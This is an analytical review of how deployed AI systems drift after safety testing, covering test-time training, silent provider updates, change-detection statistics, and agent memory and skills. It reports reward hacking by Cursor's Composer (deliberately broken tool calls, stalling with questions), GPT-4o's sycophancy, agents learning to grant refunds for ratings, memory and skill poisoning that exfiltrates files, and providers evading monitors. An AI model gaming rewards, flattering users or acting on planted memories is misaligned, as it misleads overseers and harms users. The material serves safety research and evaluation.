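*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) uses test-time training to search for one excellent solution to one problem. The method, TTT-Discover, starts with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI with about 120 billion weights. In each of 50 steps, the model writes 512 attempted solutions, a program scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts an adapter in favour of the best. The method then returns the best solution from the whole run. A run costs about $500.

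One task was to write fast code for a graphics processor. The best human entry ran in 4,531 microseconds on Nvidia's A100 chip, and TTT-Discover's ran in 2,198. The method also improved the best known bound on a problem posed by Paul Erdős, from 0.380924 to 0.380876.

The user of TTT-Discover wants the solution and doesn't need to keep the trained model. Yuksekgonul and colleagues point out that the process has no separate deployment phase, so the model need not perform well on average or on other problems. This limits the threat to the frozen-model premise, because the user can check the solution and delete the adapter. During the run, however, a model that no one has tested in its current state writes thousands of programs, and the system executes many of them. The original safety report doesn't cover that model, so the operator has to rely on the security of the environment where the programs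 run. A penalty in the training objective discourages the model from drifting far from its original behaviour, but training for a high score can push it away from that behaviour.

*Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) found that one or two training steps worked best on coding tasks in which most attempts earned informative feedback. In one setting, the success rate peaked at 55.0% after the first step and then fell. On such tasks, operators have a performance reason to keep updates small, which also helps safety. Performance and safety don't align in this way on problems that need long exploration, such as those TTT-Discover works on.

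| Design | What changes | Training signal | How often | When the input ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTT layers | A small model inside the layer | Error in reconstructing values from keys | In batches of 16 tokens | Weights reset |
| Titans | A memory network | The same kind of error, with momentum and forgetting | As tokens arrive | Memory restarts |
| End-to-end training | MLP layers in the last quarter of the network | Error in predicting the next token | About every 1,000 tokens | Weights reset |
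| Hope | A chain of MLP blocks and the memory modules | Prediction and reconstruction errors | On a different schedule for each block | Depends on the variant |
| SEAL | The model's weights, through an adapter | Statements the model wrote itself | After each new passage | Changes persist |
| TTT-Discover | An adapter | Scores for attempts at one problem | 50 steps per problem | User needs only the solution |

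### Catastrophic forgetting and refusals

A training step reduces the error on the data it receives. Unless that data includes earlier material, nothing in the calculation protects what the model learned before. In the one-number example, the second user's tokens moved W from 0.875 to 0.11, erasing most of what the model had learned from the first user. This is a small case of catastrophic forgetting, also called interference.

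Refusals are also vulnerable because they share weights with ordinary skills, as in CodeBot's case. For example, a model could give each request a score of w₁a + w₂b and refuse at 0.7 or above, where a is 1 if the request concerns software vulnerabilities, b is 1 if it asks for a working attack, and each is 0 otherwise. Both weights start at 0.5. A request for a working attack on a vulnerability scores 1, so the model refuses it. A student's question about how a vulnerability works scores 0.5, so the model answers it.

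Now the model trains on the student's question with a target score of 0 and a step size of 0.5. The weight w₁ falls to 0.25 and then to 0.125. This lowers the score for the attack request to 0.75 and then to 0.625, so after two updates the model complies, although nobody trained it on an attack request. The score fell because the two requests share a feature. Training on a question about cooking, with a and b both 0, would not have changed the refusal.

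Real networks have billions of weights, which gives them far more room to store what they learn from different tasks separately. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that, for this and other reasons, interference is milder than researchers once feared. Much of the older work used small networks trained from scratch. In wider networks, the gradients for different tasks overlap less, and pre-trained models forget less than untrained ones. The essay also notes that developers already train language models in several very different stages, which would fail if each stage destroyed the results of the last. When performance on an old task drops, the knowledge often remains in the network's inner layers, so retraining the output layers can restore performance fairly easily.

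Hope offers some support for this view. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes an experiment in which models learned two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. With ordinary in-context learning, learning the second language made the models forget the first. Adding blocks with different update speeds recovered most of what was lost, since a slower block may still hold what a faster one loses. The version with three levels scored close to a model that had learned only one language.

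The case for mild interference is stronger for skills than for refusals. An engineer can later repair a model that has forgotten some Manchu if its inner layers still encode the grammar. But if a model stops refusing dangerous requests, its inner layers may still mark them as dangerous, which doesn't help a person harmed by the answers. The success of training in stages supports the case for mild interference, but it also gives reason for concern. Post-training changes how a model behaves while leaving most of its knowledge in place, so later learning could presumably change its behaviour again without any visible loss of skill.

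Developers could still use remedies for forgetting to protect refusals. One remedy, replay, mixes old examples into new training. Replay becomes impractical when a model has to preserve thousands of complex tasks, but a provider could feasibly keep a fixed collection of dangerous requests and proper refusals. Other options in the essay include limiting updates to a small part of the network and penalising departures from the original model's outputs. For all of these, someone must decide in advance which behaviour matters.

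The published tests of these designs mostly measure ability. The Titans experiments cover language modelling, common-sense reasoning, genomics and time series. The Hope experiments cover language learning, recall and long texts, and the SEAL experiments cover factual questions and puzzles. Good scores on these tests don't show whether a model that has just trained on 100,000 tokens of harmless text still refuses a request for help with a weapon.

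Results from ordinary fine-tuning are only a rough guide. The ordinary Llama that Bakman and colleagues tested stayed safe after one small step, but a long input to the end-to-end model triggers more than a hundred steps on different layers. A direct experiment would be to give the model a long harmless text followed by a standard refusal test, once with the updates on and once with the step size set to zero. The second run is necessary because long contexts can weaken safeguards even when the weights don't change, as Pacchiardi and colleagues note.

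### How far such systems are in use

Wilf-Townsend wrote in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (18 December 2025) that no AI lab had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use. The nearest product he named was the coding assistant Cursor, whose maker retrains its Tab model several times a day. In 2026, Pacchiardi and colleagues still described changes to weights after release as a subject of research.

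Cost is one reason for the delay. Providers save money by running many users' requests through the same weights in a batch, and they lose much of that saving if each user has different weights. They also have to pay for storage. In a version of the end-to-end model with 760 million weights, 88 million change during use. At two bytes per weight, storing those would take 176 megabytes for each user and 176 terabytes for a million users, and a leading model would need far more. Resetting the weights avoids the long-term storage, but the provider still has to keep separate weights for every active session.

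*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* predicts that companies will adopt lasting updates before individual consumers do. A firm might pay for a checkpoint that keeps training on its code, internal documents and staff messages, because this would cost little compared with a senior engineer's salary. The essay also suggests that providers could compute updates offline, for instance from recent news, and share them among many customers. It reports that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, has mentioned Titans as a possible addition to future Gemini models.

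How much these products would disrupt safety testing depends on how many separate models they create. A provider could test one shared update before releasing it, much as it tests a new version now. It might also be able to test a few hundred corporate checkpoints, though each would need new tests as it kept learning. Wilf-Townsend allows that test-time training may be little more than better memory or a longer context window, which is roughly what the resetting designs provide. But if ordinary use produces lasting changes for each person, he expects "at least as many models as there are users", and no evaluator could test them all individually.

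## Updates by the provider under an unchanged name

A released model can also change without any of these architectures, because it runs on the provider's servers, where the provider can alter it at any time. A silent update is a change to the served system that the provider makes without telling users or changing the model's name. Customers who see the same name often can't tell whether the system has changed or whether the provider has repeated its tests.

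### What the name fixes

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) sort possible changes by layer. At the model layer, a provider can train the weights further or quantise them, storing each weight in fewer bits to reduce computation. At the system layer, it can change the system prompt, the input and output filters, the tools, the computation allowed per answer, or the routing that decides which model or server handles a request. The same name can also cover different products. For example, Microsoft's Azure service applies content filters to OpenAI's models by default, while OpenAI's own API does not.

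Some model names are aliases that point to whatever version the provider currently recommends. The alias deepseek-chat stayed the same for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. Other names, such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, are supposed to denote one fixed snapshot. A version number alone doesn't guarantee a fixed model. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) reports that from 8 October 2026, Google sent requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash. Google documented the switch, but customers' programs that kept calling the old name got the new model.

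Facchini also tested the dated GPT-4.1 snapshot. In September 2025 and again a year later, the model decided how much to invest in a startup whose founder's name and university varied. Each round used 5,400 requests, and the prompts were exactly the same in both rounds. In 2025 the model gave more money to founders from elite universities. A year later this premium was about a fifth smaller, and the overall pattern of bias was significantly different. Facchini couldn't identify the cause, and the only record of which model answered in 2025 is the code that sent the requests. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a date in a model's name as proof that its behaviour stays constant.

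Seven of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined publish numerical safety results. None of the nine gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model they are using is the one described in the safety report. A stronger check is feasible, since the hosting company Replicate identifies every version by a content hash, a code computed from its files.

### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, trains its Composer model on its customers' work and can release a new checkpoint as often as every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 26 March 2026) describes the cycle.

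1. Customers work with the current checkpoint, and Cursor's software records how they respond to it.
2. Cursor converts billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
3. Training adjusts all the model's weights according to those rewards.
4. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through its test suites, including its own CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, the new checkpoint replaces the old one and begins to generate the next round of data.

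The company trains on real customers because it can simulate a computer much more accurately than it can simulate the person using one. The speed of the training cycle also matters, because a slower cycle would train the model on the behaviour of an older version of itself, making it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, giving different users different versions. The model's edits stayed in customers' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues, who report these gains, give no sample sizes or margins of error for them.

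They do describe two cases of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way its designers didn't intend. Composer often has to call tools, for instance to read a file, and Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Suppose that success earns 1 and failure earns −1. On a task that the model completes 20% of the time, an honest attempt earns −0.6 on average, while a broken tool call earns 0, which is a better score. Composer learned to produce broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

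In the other case, part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, so the model could avoid a penalty for bad code by writing none. It learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, and the share of conversations with edits began to fall. Cursor's staff noticed the trend in their monitoring and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is riskier in production than in simulation but also harder to get away with, because real users are trying to get work done and will object. In their view, each hack amounts to a bug report. That seems right for these two hacks, which made the product visibly less useful, but it is much less convincing for safety. If Composer slowly became more willing to write malware, the customers who asked for it would be satisfied and nobody else would see the answers.

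The regression tests could catch such a shift if they included refusals, but the only suite that Jackson and colleagues name is CursorBench. Also, if each checkpoint only has to match the one before it, and the tests can't detect a loss smaller than half a point, a week of updates could lower the score by 16 points without any checkpoint failing. Comparing every checkpoint with one fixed reference version would expose the loss.

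### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users have already approved of a harmful change to an OpenAI model. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI replaced the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT with an updated version of the same name. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

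OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the sycophantic update to GPT-4o was released. The company had made five major updates to the model in ChatGPT since May 2024. For each, staff typically test many small training changes separately, then combine them and evaluate the resulting model. This update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

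Before release, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Its safety tests mainly covered direct harm by malicious users, along with answers to high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide. Experts also talked with the model at length, and a small number of users tried it in an A/B test. The automated results generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the model. OpenAI's staff had already discussed the risk of sycophancy, but no release test measured it. Some of the experts felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company overruled them because of the automated and A/B test results.

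The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault. OpenAI judged its A/B tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were also part of the new reward, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well on that measure.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI clearly saw the problem. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier model, which took about 24 hours. The system called GPT-4o had changed three times in less than a week. OpenAI hadn't announced the original update prominently because it expected the effects to be subtle. Afterwards it promised to add sycophancy tests, to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B test results are good, and to announce even subtle updates.

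OpenAI ran a fairly broad review of the new checkpoint instead of assuming that the old results would carry over, but the review missed a property that the training had changed. This is a risk every time a provider updates a model and retests only part of its behaviour.

### A reward that spread beyond its setting

A provider that retests only the setting it has trained can miss changes in other settings. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives a harmless example. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, and "gremlin" rose by 52%. The habit grew stronger in GPT-5.4.

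OpenAI traced the rise in goblin mentions to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which prompted the model to use playful language. This setting produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all goblin mentions, about 78 times as many mentions per response as the other settings. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored answers with goblins or gremlins above other answers to the same problem. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it.

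The creatures probably spread through training on the model's own writing. Rewarded answers contained them, later training reused some of those answers as examples, and the model then produced more of them. GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction against mentioning goblins to its coding tool, Codex. According to Gizmodo's *'The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us'*, the instruction appeared twice in the prompt and also covered raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

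Most of this growth happened between models with different names, so it was not a silent update. One change did happen under a fixed name: goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped after OpenAI retired the Nerdy setting in mid-March. A reward applied in one setting altered behaviour in others, so a provider that retrains a model for one purpose has to retest the rest of its behaviour too. A growing willingness to agree with false claims would have been much harder to trace than mentions of goblins, which are easy to count.

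### Changes outside the weights

In August and early September 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models got worse answers. In *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), Anthropic attributes this to three bugs in the infrastructure serving the models and says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. One bug affected Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, and another affected Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September, according to company notices quoted in Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025). *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) lists routing errors and corrupted output, including stray foreign characters, among the faults.

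*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) points out that infrastructure bugs affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests at the peak, yet went undetected for weeks. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the complaints had at first looked like normal variation, and Anthropic was serving Claude on three different hardware platforms. If an evaluator had tested Sonnet 4 on correctly working servers, the results would have been accurate for the checkpoint but would not have described what some customers received.

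In spring 2026, Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, deteriorated for different reasons, which the company explained in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

| Change to Claude Code | Dates in 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Users found the tool less intelligent |
| Bug that deleted earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for an hour | 26 March to 10 April | The model became forgetful and repetitive |
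| System-prompt line limiting the length of responses | 16 to 20 April | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

Customers who used the same models through the API were unaffected. A message in the product explained the first change. The prompt line is more instructive because Anthropic had tested it for several weeks and found no regressions. Staff found the drop only after users complained and they ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

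A system prompt can also change without the company's approval. In three incidents in 2025, altered system prompts reached users of xAI's chatbot Grok on the social network X. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. If xAI's explanation is correct, an employee could change how a released model behaved without retraining it. Comparing the model's weights with the tested checkpoint would not have revealed the change.

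### How outsiders detect a change

The simplest method is to ask a model the same questions at different times and compare its scores. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou made this well known in 2023, when they compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large differences in mathematics, code and answers to sensitive questions. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 was getting worse, but the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the tests didn't support this. The code test failed any answer that wouldn't run exactly as written, and the June version had started to put formatting marks around its code. The mathematics test asked whether numbers were prime, and all of them were, so a model that switched from always guessing "yes" to always guessing "no" appeared to lose its ability. Chauvin and colleagues also note that the compared versions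 were openly different. The 2023 study is best read as early evidence that behaviour can change a great deal between versions, but it didn't establish a loss of ability or a hidden change to a fixed snapshot.

Repeating benchmarks is also expensive. The DailyBench project tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the problem as a standard statistical one, deciding whether two samples come from the same distribution. The tester collects answers to the same prompts from a trusted copy of the model and from the provider, or from the provider at two different times. The test counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. Suppose two answers from the same source share 20 of 50 tokens on average, while answers from different sources share 14. The statistic is 20 + 20 −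 2 × 14 = 12. If the sources were identical, it would be close to zero. To check whether 12 could be due to chance, the tester shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and counts how often the statistic is at least 12.

With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median 77.4% chance, at a 5% false-alarm rate, of detecting that a model had been quantised or watermarked (altered so that its text carries a hidden statistical mark). It also had a better than even chance of detecting 42 steps of fine-tuning, even when the fine-tuning data was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues checked 31 endpoints for Meta's Llama models (an endpoint is one model as served by one company). Eleven differed from the weights that Meta had published.

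A company could try to make a change harder to detect by sending only some requests to a cheaper version. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) addresses this by taking one answer per prompt from the provider and ranking it among several from a trusted copy. If the models are the same, the ranks across prompts should spread evenly from lowest to highest. Like the Llama audit, this method needs a trusted copy, which outsiders don't have for closed models.

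Log-probability tracking gets more information from each request. Some providers return the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to its most likely next tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the single letter "x", asked for one token in reply, and averaged each token's value over ten requests. If one token's average moves from −0.50 to −0.62 and another's from −1.20 to −1.10, the mean absolute shift is 0.11, and the tester again uses shuffling to check whether that is more than noise. The method can detect a single step of fine-tuning. Across 290 altered models, it scored 0.915 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of changed from unchanged models. Model Equality Testing scored 0.670 on the same set. One request an hour costs about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

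The team then monitored 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with openly published weights. They found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Facchini's later result for GPT-4.1 is consistent with this, since the monitoring ended in 2025 and flagged only large, abrupt shifts. When the researchers asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, two said they couldn't share details and two didn't reply.

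Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return log probabilities. The newest method for detecting changes, which Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, needs only the model's text output. It uses prompts for which the two most probable next tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature zero, where the model picks its most probable token, such a prompt sometimes yields one token and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change in the weights breaks the tie, and the model then always returns the same token.

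To find prompts for which two tokens are about equally likely to come next, the tester tries random short inputs three times each and keeps those that give different answers. The tester samples five of these prompts 50 times each for reference, then three times each at every later check. If the two tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model will give three identical answers to one prompt a quarter of the time, but it will do so on all five prompts in only about one in a thousand checks. The method scored 0.9 on the same kind of scale at a cost of $2.20 a year, and 0.87 for models altered by a single fine-tuning step. A search of 131 commercial endpoints found such prompts on 78% of them.

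In a separate trial, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One was confirmed by the public changelog of Together AI, a hosting company. On 29 January, the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model with seven billion weights to a different one with 14 billion.

### From a detected change to a safety judgement

These tests react to almost anything, including new graphics processors and updated serving software. At one endpoint, log-probability tracking raised an alarm when the decoded tokens changed but the probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in tokenization. An alarm shows that the output distribution has changed, but not why, or whether the model has become more dangerous, safer or neither.

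The size of the shift is only a rough guide to its importance. Gao and colleagues found that the statistical distance between endpoints accounted for about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed on coding problems. They didn't make the same comparison for refusals, where a small overall shift could matter a lot if it changed the responses to a few dangerous requests.

The detector can also miss changes that affect safety. If a provider removes a filter that acts only on questions about weapons, the response to "x" will stay the same. A provider could recognise the monitoring requests and answer them with the old model, although it would risk its reputation if anyone found out.

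The cheap tests are therefore most useful for deciding when to rerun the expensive safety tests. A customer or regulator could check a model every hour and rerun the safety tests only after detecting a change. But contracts may prevent this, since six of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall studied have terms that forbid benchmarking or could plausibly be read that way. The original model may also no longer be available. Of the four models that Facchini audited in September 2025, only the GPT-4.1 snapshot was still available by the same route a year later. Providers had retired two of the others, and the third was no longer offered through the service that Facchini had used.

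*Test Before You Deploy* proposes that customers treat a model update like an update to any other software they depend on. An automatic gate would run the customer's own safety and performance tests on the new version and block it if it failed. This could work well for announced updates, provided that the old version stays available while the tests run. Facchini found that providers' notice periods range from zero to six months. With a silent update, the new version is already in use before the customer can test it.

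## Long sessions, stored memory and self-written skills

A system's behaviour can also change when the provider changes nothing and the weights stay fixed, because the text in the context window grows during a conversation and stored memory can carry some of it into later conversations.

### Within one conversation

*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) reports tests in which simulated users made harmful requests over many turns. In one branching set of conversations with a Llama model, nearly all the opening replies were safe, but only about 45% were safe at a depth of 11. Conversations that continued to a depth of 101 became even less safe. The users' messages grew safer over time, but the model's replies didn't recover to match. Earlier requests and unsafe replies remain in the context and may influence later replies, although the experiment doesn't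 establish that they are the only cause of the decline.

A model's replies can get worse over a conversation even when the user isn't hostile. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) tested models on child safety and found that repeated follow-up questions about subjects such as self-harm, health and family gradually weakened several models' replies. Replies to harmless prompts mostly held steady.

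A user can undo this kind of drift by starting a new chat, unless the system has saved something from the old one.

### How a memory system works

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all keep notes about their users. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design, which has four steps.

1. The system picks out facts and preferences from a conversation. ChatGPT may do this at every turn, and Claude at the end of a session.
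2. It saves them as short statements in plain text.
3. When a new session starts, it selects the statements to use. Many products simply take all of them.
4. It places them in the system prompt, ahead of the user's question.

In use, the model receives the saved statements followed by the new question. A tester who enters only the question is therefore testing a different input.

Some systems are more selective at the third step. They convert each statement and the question into vectors and keep only statements whose similarity to the question exceeds a threshold. A note about a nut allergy might score 0.8 against a question about dinner and 0.2 against one about tax, so a threshold of 0.6 would include it only for the dinner question. Other systems use a second model to choose the statements.

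Agents, systems that carry out tasks through a series of actions, can save lessons as well as facts. After each task, the agent condenses the record of its actions and any feedback into a short piece of advice. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from simulated household tasks. One lesson is to find an object before trying to use it. Another is that extra steps do no harm as long as the agent completes the main task.

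### What stored facts do to a chat assistant

Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models for two failures. In cross-domain leakage, an irrelevant memory affects an answer, as when details of someone's schooling influence a reply about their health. In memory-induced sycophancy, the model defers to a belief stored in memory when the question calls for an objective answer. The median failure rates were 53% for leakage and about 97% for sycophancy. GPT-5.2 did best, at 4% and 59%.

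These figures overstate how often memory causes failures in ordinary use, because the team used a search procedure that favoured combinations of memories and questions likely to make models fail, and counted a failure if any one of three answers was bad. The controls give better evidence about the cause. Giving models memories from a different test case cut leakage by a factor of two to twelve, and switching memory off substantially reduced sycophancy.

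Stricter retrieval helps, but it removes most of the benefit of having a memory. Raising the similarity threshold from 0 to 0.6 reduced average leakage from 50% to zero and sycophancy from 88% to 14%, but it also raised the failure rate on questions that needed a memory from 20% to 97%.

### Learning from harmless tasks

Zhao and colleagues asked whether an agent becomes less safe when it learns only from harmless tasks. They tested seven models, all with fixed weights. In the main web experiment, agents built up a memory from 812 tasks on simulated shopping, forum, software and content-management sites. The researchers then froze the memory and gave the agents harmful requests from two other test sets, BrowserART and Agent-SafetyBench. In the household experiment, agents learned from 269 harmless tasks in a simulated home and then faced 269 hazardous ones. At each step, the agent received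 the three most relevant memory items.

The table gives the percentage of harmful tests that ended in unsafe behaviour, before and after learning.

| Model | BrowserART | Agent-SafetyBench (web) | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0 → 50.0 | 56.9 → 63.6 | 21.2 → 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0 → 23.0 | 34.6 → 37.7 | 30.1 → 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 → 61.0 | 39.7 → 42.5 | 24.5 → 36.4 |
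| Qwen3-235B | 39.0 → 53.0 | 45.9 → 51.1 | 25.3 → 28.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.0 → 76.0 | 51.8 → 54.2 | 20.1 → 27.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.0 → 73.0 | 56.2 → 58.1 | 20.4 → 29.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 → 77.0 | 56.6 → 58.4 | 15.6 → 21.2 |

Every model got worse on every test, though by as little as two points in some cases. When the agents kept adding to their memories during the experiment, unsafe behaviour typically rose early and then stayed high. In the longest run, which lasted more than 800 steps, Qwen3-32B's rate of unsafe behaviour on Agent-SafetyBench rose slowly from about 52% to over 55% and never returned to its original level.

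Longer prompts alone don't explain the change. GPT-4o's rate on BrowserART was 37% before learning, 51% with memories, and 38% when extra instructions of the same average length replaced the memories.

The content of the memories seems to matter because it is all about getting things done, and harmless tasks offer few lessons about when to stop. In one case the agent had to light a candle and put it in a cabinet, which is a fire hazard. It retrieved general advice about activating key components, moving objects and breaking a task into steps, judged all three items relevant, and planned to put the lit candle in the cabinet. Retrieving more items at a time made the agents less safe, even though each item was harmless.

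Part of the measured decline in safety reflects a gain in competence. The researchers found that in some cases that flipped from safe to unsafe, the agent had previously failed only because it formatted its output badly, and the memories fixed this. These cases made up at most 17% of the flips on BrowserART, but between 18% and 39% in the household tests. The agents in these cases did not lose a safeguard, but their new behavior is still unsafe.

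Zhao and colleagues next let agents learn from a mixture of harmless tasks and 50 harmful ones. When the memory recorded successful completions of the harmful tasks, safety fell further. When it recorded refusals, unsafe behaviour rose much less, but the agents completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because they refused too much. A developer therefore can't expect to restore the original behaviour just by adding examples of good refusals to the memory.

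### Memory, tools and workflows compared

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, use "misevolution" for harmful changes that arise as an agent improves itself. They tested four parts of an agent separately, only one of which involves new weights.

| Part that changed | How it changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Models trained on tasks they had generated themselves | Safety fell in every model tested this way, gradually over a 200-step run |
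| Memory | A coding agent saved strategies from three rounds of software tasks | Refusals of harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4% |
| Tools | Agents wrote a tool for one task and reused it in a riskier one | 65.5% of cases were unsafe, averaged over eight models |
| Workflow | An optimiser revised the agent's procedure for coding tasks over 20 rounds | Refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6% |

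The rows come from different agents and tests, so the sizes of the changes aren't comparable. In the memory row, refusals fell by 45 percentage points, but the share of requests that ended in successful harm rose by only 20 points, from 0.6% to 20.6%. Evidently, many of the attempts that the agent no longer refused did not succeed.

The workflow result shows how a safeguard can weaken without anyone writing an unsafe instruction. The optimised procedure generated three answers to each problem and selected one, favouring more detailed answers. This is sensible for ordinary programming, but when the request was for malware, it meant selecting a working connection to an attacker's server over a harmless imitation.

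Shao and colleagues also simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds, testing it every ten. Its safety was stable and then collapsed at round 60. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund shortly before and received a high rating. It then treated refunds as the way to earn good ratings. An evaluator who stopped at round 50 would have reported a stable system.

Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references and decide independently raised refusals from 54.4% to 66.9%. The gain is worthwhile for one added instruction, but it recovers only about a quarter of the loss.

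### Skills, workflow rules and shared notes

A skill is a saved procedure, usually a text file, that an agent can follow again when a similar task comes up. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks a coding agent to set up a script that sends private configuration files to an outside address, and to save the procedure as the team's standard. Much later, someone asks for the standard scripts in a new copy of the project. The agent finds the skill, follows it and sends out the files. The second request contains nothing harmful, and the agent handles it safely when it doesn't have the skill.

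To measure this, the team ran sequences of 21 tasks, alternating malicious tasks with related harmless ones. They erased everything between tasks except the skill library, then finished with three harmless tasks in a new session. They tried 21 combinations of agent software and skill-writing method, all running the same model. Every combination wrote unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them in the new session, and 15 caused harm there.

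When Mao and colleagues replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, average harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. This is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' finding that harmless experience was enough to make agents more willing to carry out harmful requests, because Mao and colleagues measured harm that nobody in the new session had requested. That kind of harm mostly required a harmful example to copy. An evaluator who tests only for refusals would miss unrequested harm.

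Agents can store experience in many other places. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, an October 2026 survey of 683 papers, Chen, Feng and colleagues list the prompt context, long-term memory, searchable document collections, tools and their permissions, skills, workflow rules, shared files and the model itself. They point out that moving a statement between stores can change its effect without changing its wording. For example, a web page might say that a certain customer prefers the fastest option even if it costs more. On the page, this is only a claim. If the agent saves it in memory, it becomes a preference, and if it is copied into a workflow rule, it may direct many later tasks. In a template for tool calls, it can lead the agent to spend the customer's money.

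Shared memory can spread the effect to other agents. Chen and colleagues describe research in which a corrupted note passed from one agent's private memory into a common store, and agents that had never encountered the original attack then acted on it. Testing each agent alone, with its own notes, would not reveal this.

### Planted memories

An attacker can exploit an assistant's memory without direct access to it. If the assistant reads a web page, e-mail or document containing planted text and saves some of that text, it may influence a later session in which the attacker plays no part. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that such attacks planted the intended memory in 24 of 25 attempts on ChatGPT and 24 of 25 on Claude.

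A planted memory doesn't always affect what the model does. In the same research, attacks designed to change the model's answers succeeded from start to finish in 41% to 74% of cases when the later question was close to the attacker's subject. Attacks meant to trigger an action succeeded in 3% to 66%. When the question was unrelated, success was at most 5%, because the system rarely retrieved the planted entry. *MemPoison* (2026) found that poisoned memories shifted 55% to 67% of answers across ten undefended agents, and that entries arriving through tools or other agents were more dangerous than those from users. Some earlier figures were higher, with over 95% of injections succeeding, but *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) notes that they came largely from idealised settings.

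*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) finds little work on defences, and *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports that existing defences against malicious instructions in a model's input only partly cover memory. The latter also finds that saving and retrieving entries freely makes a memory more useful but gives attackers more opportunities.

Checking entries both when the agent writes them and when it retrieves them looks promising. Mao and colleagues built a system that does this for skills. One model flags unsafe passages, and another is allowed only to delete or narrow them. In the new session, the system cut one agent's harm rate from 21.3% to 4.0%, but the share of harmless tasks completed also fell, from 53% to 41%. A version that also checked whether the repaired skill still worked kept completion at 52%, with harm at 5.3%.

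### Why an empty memory is the wrong test

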